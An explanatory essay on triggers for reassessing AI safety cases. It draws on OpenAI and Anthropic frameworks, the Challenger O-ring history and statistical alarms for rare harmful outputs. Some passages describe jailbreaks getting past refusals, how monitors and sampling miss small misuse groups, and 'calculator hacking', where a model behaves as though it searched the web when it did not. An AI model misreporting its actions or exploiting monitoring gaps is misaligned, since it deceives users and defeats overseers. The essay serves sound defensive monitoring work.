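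A filter for incidents cannot also determine when to reassess a safety case. For example, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues discarded this incident because AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause. But if a safety case claims that the developer acts on serious warnings, such an event should reopen it.

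### Triggers in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks

The broadest trigger in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that fall under the EU's AI Act. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined", it will reassess the risks and then update the model's safety report. The framework gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. This is close to reopening the argument, because the test covers the reasons for accepting the risk as well as the harm. But the word "materially" leaves most of the decision open, so reviewers could disagree about whether the fraud on the example model qualifies.

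OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The first exemption is a weak point because a newly discovered way around the model's refusals can invalidate a safety argument without changing the model's capabilities. A developer would have to catch such a discovery under the broader trigger.

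Another provision could produce much more specific triggers. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the reasons, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For the example model, one condition might be that an outsider reports serious misuse that monitoring had missed for more than seven days. Anyone could check whether that had happened. OpenAI's framework gives no examples of the conditions it records, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are this precise.

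Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, relies mainly on a regular schedule, with a Risk Report on Anthropic's models published every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis of an individual model when it publicly releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also does so within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed. Both conditions concern the arrival of a more capable or riskier model, and neither mentions incidents.

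A jailbreak that defeated the safeguards on an existing public model would therefore not, by itself, require a new analysis before the next Risk Report. Anthropic could still examine it in the meantime, since the policy includes bug bounties (payments to people who report weaknesses) and other ongoing assessment of jailbreak threats. But the published argument could stay unchanged for months after someone had refuted part of it.

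Shorter intervals between assessments can make them less thorough. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed teams to evaluate frequently rather than thoroughly. A trigger tied to events would avoid that problem, since the team would do the extra work only when there was something to examine. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. OpenAI's broad trigger has the same weakness, because the company itself judges whether its reasons still hold.

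### Who decides, by when, and what happens meanwhile

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. OpenAI's section on updating safety reports doesn't specify who makes the decision or how soon an update must be finished after an incident. Its rules for changing the framework itself are more exact. OpenAI must publish any change within 30 days, and material changes also go to two boards or their committees.

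The NRC separates a quick decision from a careful one. Within several days of an event, staff roughly estimate the risk to help decide how closely to inspect the plant. The precursor analysis comes later, when more information is available, and a second analyst checks it. If the draft identifies a precursor, the operator has 30 days to comment. In 1998 the commissioners also insisted that the work remain independent of the NRC's licensing functions. An AI developer could similarly let its incident team reopen the argument on its own authority, and have people who had no part in approving the release decide whether its conclusion still holds.

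*Interim measures* are restrictions or pauses that apply during the reassessment. At American nuclear plants, for example, operating rules limit how long a safety system may be out of action. When an electronic fault disabled a high-pressure cooling system at the Hatch plant in December 2023, the operator had 14 days to restore it and took about four hours. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's sets a comparable limit for a safeguard that has stopped working. OpenAI's response teams contain incidents as they see fit. Anthropic states that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to improve safety, but it commits to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors' progress or safety measures.

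The cost rule can help the developer choose a measure. Suppose the review of the detection claim takes 20 days, and closing the example model to new users costs $10,000 a day, or $200,000 in total. If the claim is false, the closure would prevent an expected $4 million of harm during the review, so it is worthwhile once the probability that the claim is false exceeds 5 per cent. Extra staff to read alerts might cost $20,000 and prevent half as much harm, which lowers the threshold to 1 per cent. The developer should therefore often start the review first, add staff on modest suspicion and restrict access only on stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is irreversible and large enough to justify closing access at once.

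It should also settle in advance what happens if the review overruns. The restriction should stay in place until someone re-establishes the claim, because the developer still has the burden of proof. If the restriction lapsed automatically, a slow review would lead to full access being restored before anyone had decided it was safe.

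## Weak and ambiguous signals

The cost rule depends on the probability that a claim is false, and many events barely change that probability. A *weak signal* is an event that is almost as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose a user boasts online that the example model taught him to hack. Because people exaggerate, the developer would expect nearly as many such boasts if its capability claim were true as if it were false.

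The factor of five in the fraud calculation was a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an event if the claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true. Multiplying the odds that the claim is false by this ratio gives the new odds. A developer who sees a 5 per cent chance that the claim is false starts with odds of 5:95. An event with a ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to 6:95, or only about 6 per cent. An event with a ratio of 4 raises them to 20:95, or about 17 per cent, so the claim is still probably true.

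Several such events can add up to a strong case. Three independent events with a ratio of four raise the odds to 320:95, or about 77 per cent. With a ratio of 1.2, it would take about 23 events to reach the same probability. Events are independent if, whether the claim is true or false, one doesn't make the others likelier. If three users each discover a way past the refusals on their own, the developer can count three events, but if all three copied it from the same forum post, there is only one event and the probability stays at about 17 per cent. The developer should therefore find out where reports came from before adding them up.

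Quiet periods are also evidence. Suppose a certain kind of event would occur in 40 per cent of months if a safety claim were false, and in 10 per cent if it were true. A month without such an event then has a likelihood ratio of 60/90, which lowers the probability that the claim is false from 5 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. Someone who counts only the alarming months will overstate the danger. Omitting uneventful cases can also hide a danger, as it did in NASA's analysis before the Challenger accident.

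### O-ring damage before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch either ring.

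After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a booster O-ring by 0.053 inches. Thiokol later adopted a weaker claim, that some erosion was tolerable. It calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test an O-ring still sealed with simulated erosion of 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5 per cent.

On a flight in April 1985, the main ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring held, but the gas damaged it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal status for serious safety problems, and then waived it for every later flight. He believed the leak test had missed a faulty seal because its pressure was too low, and that testing at a higher pressure would prevent a repeat. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to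 him that if the erosion analysis was wrong for the nozzle joints, it was also suspect for the field joints, which connected the booster's segments.

The higher test pressure also had the side effect of blowing holes in the putty that protected the rings. The field joints had been tested at the higher pressure since early 1984. The Commission's flight-by-flight table shows field-joint damage on one of the nine flights before that change and on six of the 15 after it.

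There was evidence that the rings sealed less well in the cold. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its rings at 53°F, the lowest temperature so far, and soot got past the main rings in both boosters. Thiokol then tested how quickly a compressed ring would spring back to follow moving metal. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

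### The missing flights

On the evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters predicted about 26°F for the morning. In a teleconference, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Someone objected that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. The managers compared the temperatures of the damaged flights and saw no pattern. They did not include the undamaged flights, which the Commission later added.

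| Ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The damage at 75°F was a weak signal about the effect of cold, because rings could suffer damage in warm weather whether or not cold increased the risk. The warm flights without damage were much more informative. They showed that damage was unusual in warm weather, which made damage on all four cold flights look remarkable. A Los Angeles Times (1986) extract from the Commission's findings gives a similar result for air temperature, with damage on four of 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every colder one.

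The Commission concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F, a strong conclusion to draw from four flights. Its count leaves out the nozzle joints. With those included, its own table shows damage on ten of 19 warm flights, not counting one whose boosters sank before engineers could inspect them. All four cold flights also took place after the change in test pressure, and that change might explain their damage. But among the 15 flights after the change, the field joints were damaged on all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the six damaged flights would include all four cold ones about once in 90 times. A coincidence is somewhat more likely than that, because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. Even so, the full record gave the managers good reason to take the engineers seriously.

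### The normalization of deviance

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recounts that she began studying the accident as a likely case of misconduct. She changed her mind when actions that the Commission had called rule violations turned out to follow NASA's rules. Waivers, for example, were formal exceptions that managers could grant after an additional review. She called her explanation the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually come to accept as normal what departs from their original expectations.

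At NASA, engineers first treated O-ring damage as a possible sign of danger. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, the shuttle flew safely, and the decision became a precedent for the next one. Vaughan describes the signals as mixed at first, because several flights without damage would follow a repair. Some were weak because the damage seemed to have an unusual cause. Later the damage became so frequent that people took it for granted, when the repetition should have increased their doubts. Senior managers saw little of the detail, because thick packages of engineering charts had been cut to two pages and ten minutes of discussion by the final review before a launch.

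Safe landings were also weaker evidence than they seemed. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) reports that NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per launch, while the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, put it at about one in 100. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger accident. That record was almost certain if management was right, but it still had a probability of about 79 per cent (0.99^24) if Feynman was right. It therefore favoured management's estimate by a factor of less than 1.3, although the two estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

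Vaughan also argues that hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the Commission heard public testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. It was shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, without noticing that NASA used them for other parts of the shuttle too. Someone who works backwards from the accident will pick out the O-ring warnings from the many problems engineers were dealing with at the time.

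Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the launch, complained to Vaughan that she made those involved "sound like puppets". In a harsher review of her book, Allinson argues that "mistake" is the wrong word for a series of choices, since NASA's leaders had knowingly cut safety staff and testing, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. He also argues that following the rules doesn't excuse anyone if the rules are bad.

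Vaughan's account fits the early flights better than the last year before the accident. In 1981 an engineer could reasonably have thought that one damaged O-ring was an isolated problem. By the summer of 1985, NASA knew of erosion nearly twice the supposed maximum, which was not a weak signal. Vaughan plays down Boisjoly's July 1985 memo warning of catastrophe, because "catastrophe" was a standard NASA category for the effects of a failure. But that doesn't explain why he also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. Her theory still gives a reason to set triggers in advance, because people who decide after each event whether it is tolerable can end up accepting something they would have rejected at the start.

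### Experiments on near misses

A shuttle that landed safely with a badly damaged ring had a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations learn little from such events because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguished this feeling from the risk calculated from the statistics. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same failure data, but only one group also received a paragraph about near misses. This design separates the effect of the near misses from that of the known failure rate.

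Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied only near misses that depended on chance, in situations such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2015) reproduced in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur went on to underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions. Near misses do not always have this effect, and Tinsley and colleagues also examined when they lead people to take action.

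Feeling a little safer after a lucky escape can be rational, because an escape is slightly more likely if the system is robust. The mistake is to give the escape too much weight. Experiments with imagined hazards cannot show how much a lucky escape would reassure engineers who know a system well and face a deadline.

A developer can at least avoid describing luck as success. When only a server outage stops an attack, recording the incident as "no harm" encourages readers to feel reassured. It would be better to write that no safeguard stopped the attack and that it would probably have worked without the outage.

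### The burden of proof

Boisjoly told the Commission that the teleconference had reversed the usual burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night its engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, first recommended against launching, but changed his mind after a colleague told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He later said that they "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Feynman pointed out that such proof was impossible, because five of the seals did not fail even on the day of the accident.

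The best argument for making doubters prove their case is that complex systems always give someone a reason to worry. Mulloy told the Commission that NASA had no temperature limit for the joints and had flown successfully 24 times without one. Thiokol was proposing a new limit on the eve of a launch, and Mulloy thought it might ground the shuttle until April. Boisjoly could not put a number on his concern. Vaughan adds that more than 700 shuttle parts had the same criticality rating as the boosters. If an unquantified worry about any one of them could have stopped a launch, the shuttle might never have flown.

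False alarms could be an even bigger problem for an AI developer. Suppose the example developer receives 1,000 worrying reports a year, and five of them point to a false claim. A filter that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest would start about 104 reviews, of which 100 would be false alarms. Closing the model for 20 days each time would add up to 2,080 days of closure a year. Long before that, the staff would probably start dismissing alarms by reflex, as train drivers do when a warning buzzer sounds too often.

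Allinson argues that the burden of proof belongs to whoever wants to put lives at risk, since nobody can prove that a launch is 100 per cent unsafe. Requiring doubters to supply proof also lets an organisation protect a claim by not running the tests that might refute it. Boisjoly said that he and a colleague had been trying since October to get more data on how the rings behaved.

The two sides can both be right if the burden of proof starts with the doubter and then shifts to the claim's owner. The doubter should have to name a claim and explain why the event is more likely if that claim is false. This is enough to start a review, and the owner must then show that the claim still holds. The number of false alarms is a good reason not to shut a system down after every report, but a much weaker reason not to investigate.

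Thiokol's engineers had presented enough evidence to doubt that the rings would seal in time. They had a physical explanation, laboratory results and the damage from the coldest flight. Mulloy cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but those tests used a laboratory device rather than a real joint, so he had not shown that the safety claim still held. A false alarm would also have been less disruptive than he feared, because a limit of 53°F would have allowed all 24 previous launches.

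Many reports about an AI model will be too vague to meet even the modest standard of evidence needed to question its safety argument. The developer should still record them with their dates and sources, because a few dozen independent weak signals can matter a great deal. Once there are enough reports to count, the developer can set a statistical alarm on their rate.

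## Detecting a rise in rare harmful outputs

The example argument claims that at most one answer per million is harmful, so a single harmful answer cannot refute that claim. To check whether it is still true, the developer has to keep sampling answers, count the harmful ones and decide when the count is too high to be due to chance.

### What a clean sample can support

If reviewers check *n* answers and find none harmful, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate of harmful answers is about 3/*n*, or 3 in a million if they checked a million answers. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding no harmful answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) and falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. Any rate above 3/*n* would therefore have produced at least one harmful answer more than 95 per cent of the time.

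For a million clean answers the bound is three per million, which is too high to establish the example claim, so the developer would need three million clean answers. A model that gives harmful answers at a rate of exactly one per million would pass a check of a million answers 37 per cent of the time.

Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule entered the medical literature in 1975 and also applies to subgroups. If 50,000 of the million answers were in Spanish, the bound for Spanish is 60 per million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If the reviewers recognise only half of the harmful answers they read, the overall bound doubles to six per million.

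Checking by hand is also slow. At a minute per answer, a million answers would take one person about ten years.

### Counting by the week

After release, suppose the developer draws a random sample of two million answers a week from the half a billion that the model gives. If the rate is at the limit of one per million, the sample will contain two harmful answers on average. When harmful answers occur independently of one another, the weekly count *X* follows a Poisson distribution:

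P(*X* = *x*) = e^(−λ) λ^*x* / *x*!

Here λ is the expected weekly count, which is two. Suppose the developer sets an alarm to go off in any week when the count reaches six. With λ = 2, this happens in 1.7 per cent of weeks, so a false alarm occurs about once every 60 weeks. If the true rate doubles, λ becomes four, and the alarm goes off in only 21 per cent of weeks. It then takes 4.7 weeks on average to go off, and about one time in eleven it takes more than ten weeks.

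Lowering the alarm threshold to five raises the chance of catching the doubling in a given week to 37 per cent, but makes false alarms three times as common. A larger sample improves both rates. With eight million answers a week and a threshold of 15, false alarms still occur in 1.7 per cent of weeks, and the chance of catching a doubling in a given week rises to 63 per cent.

Even a good alarm of this kind would probably have missed the fraud group. Its 600 harmful answers came to 100 a week out of half a billion, so a weekly sample of two million would contain 0.4 of them on average. Even if reviewers recognised these answers as harmful, the chance of an alarm in any week would rise only from 1.7 to 3.6 per cent. Overall rates can show changes across the whole user base, but the developer needs other monitoring to find small groups.

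Reviewers could more easily spot a task split into pieces if they read whole conversations. But then a single user might contribute a dozen harmful answers in one week, so the weekly count would vary much more than the Poisson formula predicts. The developer can reduce this problem by counting accounts with at least one harmful answer instead of individual answers.

### Pooling several weeks

A weekly alarm can miss a sustained rise because it checks each week's count separately. Suppose the alarm goes off at six harmful outputs in a week, and the counts over six weeks are 2, 5, 4, 5, 3 and 4. The alarm never goes off, although the total is 23 and the developer expected 12.

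A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from week to week:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *X*ₜ − *k*), starting from *S*₀ = 0

The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. The reference value *k* is subtracted every week, so the sum tends to fall while the rate is acceptable and to rise once it is not. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends setting *k* halfway between the acceptable level and the level the chart should detect, so *k* is three in this example. The six weekly counts give sums of 0, 2, 3, 5, 5 and 6. With *h* = 6, the alarm sounds in the sixth week.

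Raising *h* reduces false alarms but delays detection. The figures below follow from the Poisson formula, with the sum at zero when the rate doubles.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more in one week | 60 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| Seven or more in one week | 221 weeks | 9.0 weeks |
| CUSUM, *h* = 4 | 85 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
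| CUSUM, *h* = 6 | 412 weeks | 6.2 weeks |

Pooling has a small advantage if the developer can tolerate a false alarm every year or so, and a large one if false alarms must be rare. The CUSUM with *h* = 6 has about half as many false alarms as the weekly alarm set at seven and detects the doubling almost three weeks sooner.

A *sequential probability ratio test* also pools weeks, but it ends with a decision between two rates. Each week the developer adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which for Poisson counts is

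*X*ₜ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

where λ₀ is the acceptable expected count and λ₁ the unacceptable one. For a doubling from two to four, this is 0.69*X*ₜ − 2. Let α be the tolerable chance of a false alarm and β the tolerable chance of missing a real doubling. The developer concludes that the rate has doubled when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and that it has not when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With α = 5 per cent and β = 10 per cent, these boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25. The same six counts would cross the upper one in the fourth week.

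*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* used these error rates to check 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts for a doubling in the odds of death. The test flagged six of 83 hospital-years, at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had flagged five, at two hospitals.

This test suits a question with a clear starting date, such as whether a new version of the model has been worse since its release, but is less suitable for a change that could come at any time. If the developer ignored the lower boundary and kept adding, 20 ordinary weeks would bring the total to about −12. If the rate of harmful outputs then doubled, the total would take about 16 weeks to return to zero. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) warns against methods that build up credit in this way. A CUSUM avoids the problem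 because its sum never falls below zero.

If a developer runs an ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level every week, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 per cent. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) points out that the obvious correction makes the tests too conservative, because it ignores the dependence between tests on accumulating data. The paper's own tests control false alarms under continuous monitoring. They are designed to detect a loss of accuracy rather than any change in the data, since many changes are harmless.

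### Watching many categories at once

Developers track many kinds of harm. If the example developer watches 20 categories, each with an expected count of two and an alarm at six, it will get at least one false alarm in about 28 per cent of weeks.

The simplest correction uses the *union bound*, which states that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1.7 per cent, the developer can allow each category a twentieth of that, or 0.08 per cent. This works even if the categories rise and fall together. But the alarm threshold in each category must then rise from six to nine, which reduces the chance of catching a doubling in a given week from 21 to 2 per cent.

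Spiegelhalter and colleagues faced this problem on a much larger scale at England's healthcare regulator, which could monitor about 200,000 CUSUMs for excess deaths. They expected so many charts to reveal some real problems, so they limited the *false discovery rate*, the proportion of alerts that are false, rather than trying to avoid even one false alarm. Keeping this rate below 10 per cent generally led to a threshold near *p* = 0.001. They fixed the threshold there because one that moved with the data was hard to explain to the public. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

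Limiting the proportion of false alerts is sensible when an alert leads only to a check that takes little effort. For the few categories in which missing a rise could be disastrous, such as help with biological weapons, the developer should accept more false alerts and investigate every alert.

### Finding the harmful answers

Nobody can read two million answers a week, so the developer needs a classifier, a program that flags answers likely to be harmful. Suppose the classifier flags 90 per cent of harmful answers (its *sensitivity*) and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones (its *false-positive rate*). If one answer in 100,000 is harmful, ten million answers include 100 harmful ones. The classifier flags 90 of these and about 10,000 harmless answers, so only about 0.9 per cent of its flags are correct. At the example claim's limit of one harmful answer per million, fewer than one flag in 1,000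 would be correct.

The raw number of flags is therefore almost useless for detecting a rise. If the rate of harmful outputs doubled from one to two per 100,000, flags per million answers would go from about 1,009 to 1,018. A change in the false-positive rate from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent would add 100 flags, more than ten times as many.

Reviewers can make the count usable by reading the flagged answers. A sample of two million answers would produce about 2,000 flags, which one reviewer could read in a week at a minute each. The developer should plot only the answers that reviewers confirm as harmful. If flagging catches 90 per cent of harmful answers, the expected count at the limit is 1.8 rather than two, and the alarm should allow for this.

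Harmful answers that the classifier misses are a harder problem. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that look for misbehaviour, scores a monitor on both its miss rate and its false alarms. But a miss rate measured on test examples may not hold for real traffic. The developer can check by having people read some unflagged answers, but so few of these are harmful that a random sample will nearly always contain none. Reading a larger share of the answers that the classifier scored just below its cut-off is more efficient. If reviewers read one in 50 of those, each harmful answer they find counts as 50 in the estimate. That estimate covers more of the harm, but it varies a lot from week to week.

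*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from another model. In one experiment, the researchers monitored a small question-answering model and introduced harder questions at step 200. The extra labels considerably shortened the average time to an alarm, while false alarms stayed below the target of 15 per cent. The experiment tracked wrong answers, which are common, so it does not show how well the method would work for one-in-a-million events.

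A developer that already knows which prompts are dangerous can estimate the rate of rare harmful answers with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then reweights them to estimate how often the real model would give them. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 answers sampled directly from the real model would usually include no harmful ones. The estimate applies to a given prompt, so the developer still has to find out how often users send prompts like it.

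### Rises with other explanations

The count of confirmed harmful outputs can rise because the measurement changed. If the developer installs a more sensitive classifier in March, reviewers will confirm more harmful answers in April even if the model behaves exactly as before. The developer should therefore keep old samples and run the new classifier on them, and run both classifiers on new traffic for a few weeks. Changes to the written instructions for human reviewers need the same care, since a broader definition of "harmful" also raises the count.

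A change in the user mix, by contrast, really does raise the rate. Suppose 80 per cent of answers go to programmers, at a rate of 0.5 harmful answers per million, and 20 per cent go to people who want companionship, at three per million. The overall rate is one per million. If the two groups become equal in size, it rises to 1.75, although the rate in each group is unchanged. The model is no worse, but the claim is now false because it concerns the answers the model gives to its actual users.

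*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found that the risk varied substantially by subject. Software development accounted for about 40 per cent of use but carried minimal risk. The most common form of severe risk, a potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations.

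Hospital statisticians handle such differences through *risk adjustment*, comparing deaths with the number expected for those patients. It became important in England after the conviction of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed more than 200 of his patients. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that monitoring could have caught him earlier. But a pilot with only crude adjustment also flagged many innocent doctors, some because they looked after elderly people in care homes. An AI developer should keep an unadjusted chart, which is evidence about the claim itself, and a second chart adjusted for the user mix, which helps to explain why the rate moved.

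A new product feature that splits each long answer into three messages would lower the rate of harmful outputs per answer without making anyone safer, while a memory feature might lead to conversations that the developer never tested. The developer can use a fixed set of prompts to check whether the model itself has changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) developed a sequential test for this in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The test has an adjustable tolerance for small changes, and it detected shifts in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts. A few hundred prompts cannot reveal a change from one to two harmful answers per million, but they might reveal a broader change in the model that caused it.

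The developer also has to choose what to compare the model's current responses with. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes measuring the distance between their distribution and either the previous period's distribution or a stored baseline. The stored baseline is the safer choice for a safety claim. If the rate of harmful outputs rose by 3 per cent a week, no week would look very different from the last, but the rate would double in about six months.

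Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from that model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. They caution that OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) during those periods. For the example developer, two expected harmful answers a week is therefore too simple a baseline. It should first measure how much the count varies in ordinary weeks and widen the limits accordingly. The sample also excluded business customers and programmers who use the models through OpenAI's interface, so it would have missed a rise confined to those users.

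### Forecasting rare outputs

All these methods work only after harmful answers appear. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such answers from samples that contained none. A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses 99 times may get a harmful answer on the hundredth attempt. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer to a given query its *elicitation probability*.

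The riskiest queries matter most, so they studied how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which increases with *p*. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ becomes roughly a straight line at high scores:

log(share above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extend it to the point where the share is 1/*n*. They use the score at that point to forecast the score of the riskiest of *n* queries.

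To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability 72 per cent of the time. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some of the misses must have been very large.

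The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test the example argument's main concern, attackers who adapt to the model. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less work than judging whether whole answers are useful to an attacker. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test set, but real ones may involve billions of queries.

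They also suggest using the method for live monitoring, with the highest elicitation probability observed so far as a measure of how close a model is to an undesired behaviour. This could warn the example developer while its samples still contain no harmful outputs. The forecast would be a reason to take larger samples, but it should not replace the count, given the size of its errors.

Williams and colleagues forecast ordinary rates instead of extremes. They took conversations with an earlier model, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. After release, they applied the same measurement to real traffic. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for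 "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

A developer that publishes such a forecast gives outsiders a figure to compare with later measurements. The forecast will still miss the rarest events. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

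### What an alarm establishes

An alarm weakens the case for the rate claim by an amount that depends on the rule that triggered the alarm. A week with six or more harmful answers is 13 times as likely if the rate has doubled as if it has not. If the developer put the chance of a doubling at 5 per cent beforehand, an alarm triggered by such a week raises it to about 41 per cent. The rate is still more likely acceptable than not, but a 41 per cent chance of a doubling is far above the cost rule's threshold for a review.

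A new jailbreak, a faulty update, an influx of new users or a more sensitive classifier could each produce the same count of six harmful answers, so the count alone does not identify the cause. The developer should first confirm that its measurement method has not changed, and then break the count down by model version, product, language and type of user. It needs both steps to tell whether the rise also casts doubt on the safeguard claim or another claim.

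In England, many alerts had innocent explanations. The healthcare regulator received 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008. After checking for data errors and unusual patients, it took up 42 with the hospitals. But innocent explanations can delay action. Alerts about Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust, began in mid-2007, and the trust repeatedly attributed them to the way it coded its records. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths and many organisational failures.

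While the cause is unknown, the developer cannot keep relying on the old estimate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that a developer may have to suspend and rebuild statistical guarantees after a monitor detects a change. The new estimate should come from fresh samples, because the rate in the weeks that set off the alarm is likely to be unusually high by chance. If ten million new answers contain four harmful ones, the 95 per cent upper bound is 0.92 per million and the developer can reinstate the claim. With five, the bound is 1.05 and the claim remains unsupported.

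## Newly published attack techniques

A published attack can count against a safety case before anyone has used it to do harm, because people who could never have discovered the method can now copy it. The example argument includes the claim that getting past the model's refusals takes many expert hours. If a researcher posts a method that any user can repeat in ten minutes, that claim is false from that day, even though the count of harmful answers has not risen.

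Other published attacks do less damage to the argument, perhaps because the researcher tested an older model or left out some of the safeguards. The developer can find out by asking five questions in order:

1. Does the attack work on this system with all its safeguards switched on?
2. How much skill and time does it now take?
3. Does it work on a whole class of requests?
4. Does it yield answers good enough to cause harm?
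5. Can the developer close the route without opening another?

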